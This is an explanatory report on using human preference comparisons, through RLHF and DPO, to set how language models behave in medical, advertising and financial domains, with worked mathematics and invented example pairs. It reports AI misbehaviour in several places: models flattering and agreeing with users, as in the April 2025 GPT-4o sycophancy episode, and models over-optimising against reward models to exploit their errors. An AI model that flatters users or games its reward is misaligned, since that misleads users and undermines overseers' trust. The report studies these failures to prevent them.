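# Using human preference comparisons to set how language models behave in specific domains

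## What is a preference comparison, and what does pretraining leave open?

A preference comparison is a judgement that one response to a request is better than another. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect thousands of these judgements and train models to produce more answers like the ones the judges chose. The method is best known for making general-purpose assistants more helpful. A hospital, an advertising agency or a bank can use it more narrowly to set how a model responds to patients, writes product copy or deals with savers, on points that the model's earlier training leaves unsettled.

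### What next-token prediction settles

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, it receives the opening of a document and has to predict the next token, then the one after that, over a very large body of text. It gives a text x₁…xₙ the probability

p(x₁,…,xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁,…,xₙ₋₁)

and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the real documents come out as probable as possible. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, and this phase, with two shorter ones that follow the same principle, took about 47 of the 56 days that their larger model needed.

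A model must learn a great deal to predict text on this scale. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the multiplication algorithm, and that continuing a forum thread requires some model of the people posting in it, including their goals and writing styles. A pretrained model, often called a base model, can therefore write like both the cautious cardiologists and the confident message-board strangers in its training text.

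The pretraining objective does not favour a cardiologist's careful advice over careless advice. Suppose that after a certain question about chest pain, 60 percent of the documents continue with careful advice and 40 percent with careless advice. A model scores best on next-token prediction by reproducing that split. A model that always gave the careful answer would score worse, because it would assign almost no probability to the careless answers that occur in the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that base models reproduce the patterns of their data "indiscriminately", including misinformation and toxicity.

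Context narrows the range of likely continuations. If the text so far reads like a hospital leaflet, careful continuations become more probable. Developers can use this to shape a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues mention an early assistant that was simply a base model prompted with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. Developers also shape the training text. The Olmo 3 team put instructions and reasoning traces into a 100-billion-token stage after pretraining to prepare the model for later stages. But a prompt or a better corpus mostly makes one kind of document more likely than another, and there may be no kind of document that matches how a particular bank wants its clients answered.

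### From examples to pairs

The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as continued training on requests paired with good responses, still with next-token prediction. The model learns to treat a question as something to answer, and to use a suitable tone and format. SFT is a sensible and often necessary first step in shaping domain behaviour.

Imitation has weaknesses, though. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. The model also has to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. And if the demonstrations are all good answers, the model sees no examples labeled as bad and has to infer what to avoid.

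A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, which provides a contrast that pretraining lacks. Models usually write the responses, so the judge only has to choose between them. Training then either fits a separate scoring model to many such pairs or adjusts the language model on them directly.

People often find it easier to choose between two responses than to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. In one extreme case, few people could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like one. The difference is smaller for text, which people can write themselves, but judging is still easier. Lambert,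 one of the Olmo 3 researchers, argues in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that it is far easier, and that someone who could not yet produce a good answer can often still pick it out from a pair. A doctor might need fifteen minutes to draft an ideal reply to a frightened patient, but only a minute to see that one of two drafts buries the advice to call an ambulance.

People also find it easier to compare outputs than to score them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked raters for absolute scores and found that the raters could not make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

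Judges often disagree, even though comparisons are easier to make. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues, judging their own tasks, agreed on the best of four texts in about 60 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A comparison also covers only the answers offered, so picking the better of two bad answers doesn't show what a good one would look like.

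### Behaviour in a domain: three invented pairs

In this report, a domain is a field of work with its own users, risks and rules about what one may say. Behaviour is what the model does with the knowledge it has: its tone, how cautious it is, when it asks a question before answering, when it refers someone to a professional, and what it omits. A model can behave badly even when it has domain knowledge, meaning facts such as what magnesium does in the body or how share prices have moved.

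Knowledge and behaviour are not fully separate. A model that never learned which symptoms are warning signs cannot learn to be urgent about the right ones, and a judge who rejects an answer for a factual error is correcting knowledge as well as behaviour. To isolate behaviour, each of the three invented pairs below consists of two answers that could both pass a fact-check.

| Request | Chosen | Rejected |
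|---|---|---|
| A man of 58 has had pressure in his chest for twenty minutes, is sweating, and wonders whether it is heartburn. | "Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack. Do not drive yourself." | "Chest discomfort has many causes, including reflux, muscle strain, anxiety and heart disease. Antacids often relieve reflux. If the pain persists, see a doctor, since it can be a sign of a heart attack." |
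| A company wants a line of copy for its magnesium tablets. | "Magnesium contributes to normal muscle function. One tablet a day, with food." | "In a clinical trial, people who took magnesium had fewer migraines. One tablet a day, with food." |
| A saver with £9,000 in the bank asks whether to buy shares. | "That depends on when you will need the money and whether you could sit through a large fall. Is this your emergency fund? Do you have any debts?" | "Over long periods shares have usually returned more than cash. A low-cost index fund is a common way to start." |

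Both replies to the man with chest pain mention a heart attack. The reply the judge chose puts the action first and leaves out the list of harmless causes, even though that list is accurate. The model learns urgency from this choice. Calling an ambulance for reflux does little harm compared with losing an hour to antacids during a heart attack.

If the trial of the tablets exists and the copy reports it correctly, the sentence about migraines is true. It is still not permissible if the judges apply a rule that copy may describe normal functions of the body but may not suggest that a food prevents or treats a disease. In that case, the model learns from the pair which claims an advertiser may make. More medical knowledge would not help the model here and might hurt, because it would have more trials to cite.

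The rejected answer to the saver is a fair summary of a textbook, but whether it is good advice depends on the saver's circumstances, and the model knows almost nothing about them. The advice might suit a thirty-year-old with a secure job and other savings, but harm someone who needs the £9,000 for a deposit in the spring. By preferring the response that asks questions, the judge teaches the model to fit its advice to the client and to avoid answering too early.

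None of these pairs is enough by itself. The chosen reply about chest pain is both more urgent and shorter than the rejected one, so from that pair alone a model could just as well learn to be brief, or to send everyone with a sore chest to hospital. The set also needs pairs in which calling an ambulance is the rejected answer, such as one about a healthy twenty-year-old whose chest muscles ache when he presses on them the day after a hundred press-ups. This kind of confusion is a practical problem. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that their larger comparison-trained model had over its imitation-trained counterpart.

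### Early history, 2017 to 2022

The work that led to today's assistants began with simulated robots and Atari games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained using the predictions as its reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

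Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They shifted the style of its prose with 5,000 comparisons and trained it to summarise with 60,000. The summarisation models were what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source text. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some apparently used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The model learned what the labellers rewarded in practice, including their shortcuts, which matters for anyone planning comparisons in a specialist domain.

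Stiennon and colleagues tightened the process in 2020 by giving labellers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring how often labellers and researchers agreed. They used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train models whose summaries people preferred to the ones the original posters had written.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to a wide range of instructions, producing the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Judges preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's output to that of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

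InstructGPT was built for general use, which made it hard for labellers to judge harm. The researchers first asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. A labeller who works within one domain has less need to speculate, because she knows that the reader is a patient, or a client with savings to lose. This may be the best argument for collecting comparisons domain by domain.

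### Preference data beside other signals in 2026

Post-training (everything after pretraining) no longer relies almost entirely on comparisons. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In 2022 and 2023, the recipe was SFT, then a reward model, which scores responses, then reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes had settled on SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a reward model, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a program checks the answer, such as a mathematical result or code that must pass a test. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 some developers train several specialist models and merge them into one.

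Developers still use preferences where no such check exists, and Lambert's lecture describes them as the signal for cases with no right answer. Each of the three domains has some qualities that a program can check and others that it can't. A program can verify a compound-interest calculation or the word count of an advert, but it has no answer key for whether a reply to a frightened man was urgent enough.

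The judge is now often another model instead of a person. In the pipeline that *OLMo-Detect* describes, GPT-4o scores candidate responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and the pipeline draws the rejected one from the rest. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference stage used 125,000 pairs from a heuristic, 125,000 from a pipeline with a GPT judge, and 10,000 from longer conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which the model goes along with the user, more than doubled after this stage. The rate was lower when the researchers trained only on the GPT-judged pairs than when they trained only on the heuristic ones, so the way a developer labels pairs can shape behaviour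 that nobody meant to specify.

An average of four general virtues also captures urgency or suitability only crudely. A developer who wants a model to learn these has to add comparisons that involve them, though the additions can be small relative to the general data. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), for example, describes adding about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs to the existing post-training data of an Arabic–English model. The researchers trained one version with only the new demonstrations and another with the pairs as well, to measure the pairs' contribution separately.

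## How does training turn comparisons into behaviour?

A few thousand preference pairs can shape a model only if training generalizes from them to requests that no judge has labelled. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model against a reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on the pairs directly. Both usually start from the same assumption, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, about how a judge's choice relates to the quality of the two answers.

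### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a positive strength s, and assumes that a judge picks A over B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). A response with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Scores are easier to work with if they can be any number, positive or negative, so one writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

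P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, judges prefer A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they prefer it 73 percent of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 percent.

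Nobody observes the scores, so a neural network has to estimate them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design. The developer takes a language model that has been through SFT and adds a layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training then minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

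This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice.

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which is one minus the predicted probability. Training changes the reward model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order, and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide gap. When judges disagree, their choices push the gap in opposite directions until the pushes balance. If 73 percent of judges prefer the urgent reply over the calmer one for the man with chest pain, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.

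The network computes its score from the text, so an adjustment made for one pair also moves the scores of similar responses to similar prompts. Learning to generalize this way takes a fair amount of data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. They used GPT-3 family models and a broad mixture of instructions, so the threshold may well differ for a newer model and a narrow field.

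### Scores are comparable only within one prompt

Suppose the reward model adds some amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The loss stays the same, because the addition cancels:

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, so a reply about chest pain that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a reply to the saver that scores 1.

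A cut-off for reward-model scores that is set on one dataset can keep a very different share of responses on another. This is a problem for a bank that wants, for example, to pass every reply scoring below a cut-off to a human adviser. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set a cut-off that kept the top 30 percent of responses in one half of a dataset. On a related dataset, the same cut-off kept between 46 and 60 percent for five of the six reward models they tested.

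In practice, though, the score levels aren't arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also subtracted from each score the reward model's average for that prompt, which leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged. When they used the adjusted scores to pick the top 30 percent of responses across all prompts, human ratings of the selection dropped for all six models. For the three models trained only on pairs, the drop was between 0.15 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These models had therefore learned something useful about which prompts had better answers, even though the pairwise loss did not require it. A developer who needs scores that are comparable across prompts can also train on ratings of single responses. In matched experiments, reward models trained to match each prompt's average rating selected better responses across prompts than models trained without that target, although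 they were sometimes slightly worse at ordering pairs.

### From scores to a changed model

The second stage of RLHF trains the language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes as π. For a prompt x it produces response y with probability π(y | x). The training objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model:

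KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y

The penalty for drifting from the reference model is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as the trained model puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The developer sets the strength of the penalty with a coefficient, β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is only accurate on text like the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may end up giving the same few high-scoring answers repeatedly.

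In practice the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This only approximates the best policy, but for the objective itself there is an exact answer. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt and collecting terms gives

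Σ π · [r − β log(π / π_ref)] = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

Suppose the reference model gives the long list of possible causes (A) to the man with chest pain 80 percent of the time and the urgent reply (B) 20 percent of the time. The reward model scores B one point higher, and β is 0.5. B's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.5) = exp(2) ≈ 7.39, and A's stays as it was. The new probability of B is

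0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 1.48 / 2.28 ≈ 65%

With A's score set to 0, one can check that this is the best compromise:

| Share of urgent replies | Average score | Penalty (0.5 × KL) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% (best policy) | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Always giving the urgent reply would be no better than not training at all. A hospital would presumably want more than 65 percent of replies to be urgent, so it could lower β or collect comparisons that produce a wider gap in the scores. At β = 0.1, B's weight is multiplied by exp(10), about 22,000, and almost every reply is urgent.

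The same formula limits what preference training can introduce. Here A and B have to stand for kinds of reply, since any exact sequence of a hundred words is improbable. If the reference model gives some kind of reply once in a million times, a one-point advantage at β = 0.5 raises that to about seven in a million, and reaching half of all replies would take an advantage of nearly 7 points. A reply with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, because the model learns from responses it has written itself, so replies it never writes are not scored. If a bank needs its model to follow a procedure that the reference model rarely or never follows, it should first demonstrate the procedure through SFT or put it in the prompt.

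### DPO: the same policy without a reward model

RLHF takes several models and a training process that is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In this form, any policy implies a set of scores. A response scores highly if the policy gives it more often than the reference model does. The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so in the Bradley-Terry probability it cancels, just as c(x) did. What makes scores incomparable across prompts is also what makes DPO possible. Putting the language model's own log-ratios into the reward-model loss gives

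DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

At the start of training the model and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that some way into training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the first and about a twentieth as likely to write the second. With β = 0.1,

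0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) = 0.62, and −log 0.62 = 0.47

The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are multiplied by a weight of β × (1 − 0.62), or about 0.04. If the model had instead favoured the rejected response, with log-ratios of −3 for the chosen response and +2 for the rejected one, the weight would be about 0.06. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model produce degenerate text.

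The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on their level. Values of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, even though the model has become less likely to write the response that the judge chose, which happens often. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that, up to a point, quality can rise while the probability of the chosen responses falls, so the fall is not a fault in itself. But a firm whose chosen responses contain wording approved by its lawyers should check how often the trained model produces that wording, because a low loss does not guarantee that it will.

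### How context enters the score

Both methods treat the prompt as part of the input, so the same response can score well after one prompt and badly after another. The prompt here is everything the model receives before it answers, which may include standing instructions from the developer, earlier messages and a client's record.

A judge compares two answers to a client who asks what to do with £50,000. One is to put most of it into a broad share fund and leave it there for ten years. The other is to keep it in cash and short-dated government bonds. If the prompt describes a 30-year-old with a steady job and a year's expenses in reserve, the judge chooses shares. If it describes a retiree who pays her rent out of these savings, the judge chooses cash. These opposite labels don't conflict, because the score of shares minus the score of cash can be +2 for the first prompt and −2 for the second.

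Pairs like these are unusually informative because both comparisons contain the same two answers, word for word. Only the client's circumstances can explain why the labels differ, since length, tone and any general preference for caution are the same in both.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built on this principle, with more than 20,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. Every preference comes with a second context that reverses it, so a judge who ignored the context could do no better than guess. Existing models used the context only partly, but a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on the datasets tested after it was trained on such reversals. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a similar weakness in models that judge by stated criteria. Where the criteria conflicted with the preference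 a model showed without them, accuracy was 26 percent lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 percent lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current judges may do better than these 2024 models, but developers should still test for reversals before relying on an automatic judge.

If the prompt omits the client's facts, the reward model cannot learn the reversal. This can easily happen by accident when an adviser labels pairs with the client's file open but the stored prompt contains only the question. Suppose 70 percent of the clients resemble the 30-year-old and 30 percent the retiree. The reward model then sees the same prompt and the same two answers with labels split 70–30, so it learns a gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of shares for every client.

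The policy then widens the split. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.5, the odds in favour of shares become (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, so the model advises the retiree to buy shares about 84 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so practically always. Optimisation has turned a mild average preference in the labels into a rule that is wrong for almost a third of the clients.

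Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing facts hidden context. They prove that, when pairs are drawn evenly and there is enough data, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives. With two answers this amounts to a majority vote, which ignores how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Suppose the younger client gains 2 units of benefit from the advice to buy shares, and the retiree loses 10. The average effect is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so cash would be the better answer to give everyone, but the labels favour shares. Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families and prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so training on users' feedback removes the information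 that the poorer students need most.

The remedy is to put the facts the judge relies on into the prompt. Sometimes that is impossible because clients don't volunteer their age or their debts. It is then better to hide those facts from the judge too, so that the judge has good reason to choose a response that asks for them, as with the saver who had £9,000.

### Over-optimisation

Even with complete prompts, the reward model only estimates what judges would prefer. Training moves the language model towards responses that score highly, which include both good responses and ones the reward model overrates. For example, if judges of financial advice tend to choose answers that mention risk, the reward model may learn to reward each warning. The language model then starts to add useful warnings after a little training, but after a lot more its replies may contain little else.

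In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a reward model. Paying people to judge each stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling (generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score). The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

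With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these two curves closely:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain is gone by d = a/b. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold rewards. The KL penalty stopped the drift earlier, but quality at a given amount of drift was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

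Random error in the scores explains only part of this. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is real. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. A fall requires another cause, such as the model moving towards responses unlike any the judges compared, where the reward model's errors can be large and all in one direction.

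DPO also suffers from over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the models drifted further from the reference model, GPT-4's preference for their summaries rose and then fell. When the penalty for drifting was weak, performance peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Smaller models relied more on length, the easiest feature to learn.

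How much drift is safe depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement that is roughly proportional to

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. As long as K is below log M, more drift can bring more quality. Beyond that, the data cannot support any further gain and the model risks exploiting errors. The logarithm makes for slow progress. On the bare formula, going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 raises the ceiling by about 13 percent.

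The results of Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on M well, though in some settings a logarithm fits about as well as the square root of one. Like Gao and colleagues, they took their labels from a reward model; theirs had 70 billion parameters. They also selected or reweighted finished responses instead of training a policy. Even so, it seems sound to advise a hospital with a few thousand comparisons to allow less drift than a laboratory with a million.

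Developers can also look for over-optimised responses directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that these responses lie much further from the SFT model's responses than normal RLHF responses do in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploiting the reward, so the reliability of this check depends on GPT-4's judgement.

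### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

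According to this account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

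A calculation with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2, even though neither signal has changed.

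Gao and colleagues' laboratory experiments used a correct standard and a flawed copy of it. In the ChatGPT episode, however, some users really did like the agreeable answers, so the reward could measure their reaction accurately and still be a poor guide to what was good for them. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal.

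The model had done well in tests before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, but its measures included thumbs ratings, so it partly repeated the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. A bank or clinic that makes client satisfaction part of the reward needs to check separately whether the advice was right, because satisfaction ratings would repeat the reward's bias.

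### What a single score leaves out

Even a well-trained reward model reduces each response to one number, which loses some of what the judges knew, including how strongly they preferred one answer. Judges often record this strength. Lambert mentions an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But developers usually reduce the grades to chosen and rejected for training, so the size of a score gap reflects how consistently judges prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If all judges slightly prefer the tidier of two layouts, training keeps pushing the scores apart. If 73 percent notice that a reply omits a dangerous drug interaction and the rest miss it, the gap settles at 1.

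A single score also merges criteria that a professional would keep apart. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the things it has to cover. A kind tone can then make up for missing advice to call an ambulance, which no doctor would accept. Some reward models, which *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls multi-value models, score each quality separately. This makes the separate judgements visible, but a standard training objective still needs one number, so the developer has to choose weights or set a minimum for any quality that the others must not offset.

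Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial alternative, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. They tried it on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted, as with a detailed answer to a dangerous request. Giving responses with a wide range a low score made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

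Scores must also form a consistent order, even when people's preferences don't. If two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

A comparison also doesn't record the reason for a choice. A compliance officer may reject an advertisement because of a single claim about migraines, but the label applies to the whole text. The reward model can learn that the claim was the cause only if other pairs vary the claim while keeping the rest similar. With written feedback, the officer would state the reason directly. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique of a response, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number. Lambert considers critiques from people a richer signal too, but says they are harder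 to collect and developers seldom use them on a large scale.

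## How is a set of comparisons for one domain built?

A preference label records which answer a judge preferred but not why, so the reason has to be inferred from the rest of the set during training. A hospital or bank therefore specifies the behaviour it wants by choosing the requests, how the two answers to each request differ, and who compares them, and any flaw in these choices becomes part of the specification.

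### Prompts that cover the hard cases

Customer chats are an obvious source of prompts, but most are routine. If the model already handles a request well, both of its answers will be good and the judge's choice will depend on wording. An expert's time is better used on requests where the model makes mistakes.

Model failures tend to cluster in certain specialties and types of prompt. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices between model answers by at least 736 clinicians, who also graded the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. Dangerous answers, defined as those scoring −1 or lower for harmlessness or accuracy, made up 38.2 percent of answers in pathology and 3.6 percent in reproductive health. Accuracy failures rose from 24 percent on shorter case descriptions to 39 percent on longer ones. The models and tasks differed between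 specialties, so these figures do not isolate the effect of difficulty, but a hospital could use similar figures to decide where it needs more prompts.

It also helps to list the facts that change the right answer, such as a saver's debts or when he needs the money, and to write prompts that vary one fact at a time.

A model can draft such cases, although experts will reject many of them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical dilemmas that a model drafted from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60, and edited almost half of the remaining 50.

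Real requests still belong in the set, because invented patients tend to write more clearly than real ones. In *IIMedGPT*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025) built preference data for a Chinese medical model from 10,000 random samples of its earlier training data and 5,000 items from outside it, to cover both familiar and unfamiliar requests. They split each conversation into parts that annotators labeled separately, so each label applied to one exchange rather than a whole consultation.

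### Two responses that differ in the right way

The simplest way to get two responses is to sample twice from the model being trained. The pairs then contain mistakes this model makes. If the model never produces the response the judge should choose, someone has to write that response or edit an existing one so that only the behaviour at issue changes.

*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) used a controlled design of this kind to evaluate two programs that simulate patients. Physicians read two versions of a conversation that differed only in the patient's final reply and chose the more realistic reply, so nothing earlier in the conversation could explain their choice.

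Length needs a separate check. Elhassan and colleagues found that the answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected. Before training, a developer can count how often the preferred response is the longer one. If this happens in 70 percent of pairs, a reward model can get 70 percent of them right by measuring length alone. It is better to add pairs in which the shorter reply should be preferred than to force every pair to equal length, because a reply that asks two necessary questions is longer for a good reason.

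### Written instructions: the IIMedGPT criteria

Judges need to know what "better" means before they start. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators three criteria, in descending order of importance:

| Priority | Criterion | What the reply must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Give scientifically accurate and safe information; admit ignorance; keep to medical ethics and decline requests that would breach them |
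| 2 | Professionalism | Understand what the patient wants; ask for relevant details about their condition |
| 3 | Fluency | Explain complex information simply; stay friendly, enthusiastic and free of contradictions |

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. One reply is warm and clear and says yes. The other is stiff, but it warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and asks which tablets she takes. The judge picks the second because it is safer, without comparing fluency. Judging safety first keeps a pleasant tone from making up for dangerous advice in the labels, though a reward model trained on those labels may still confuse tone with safety.

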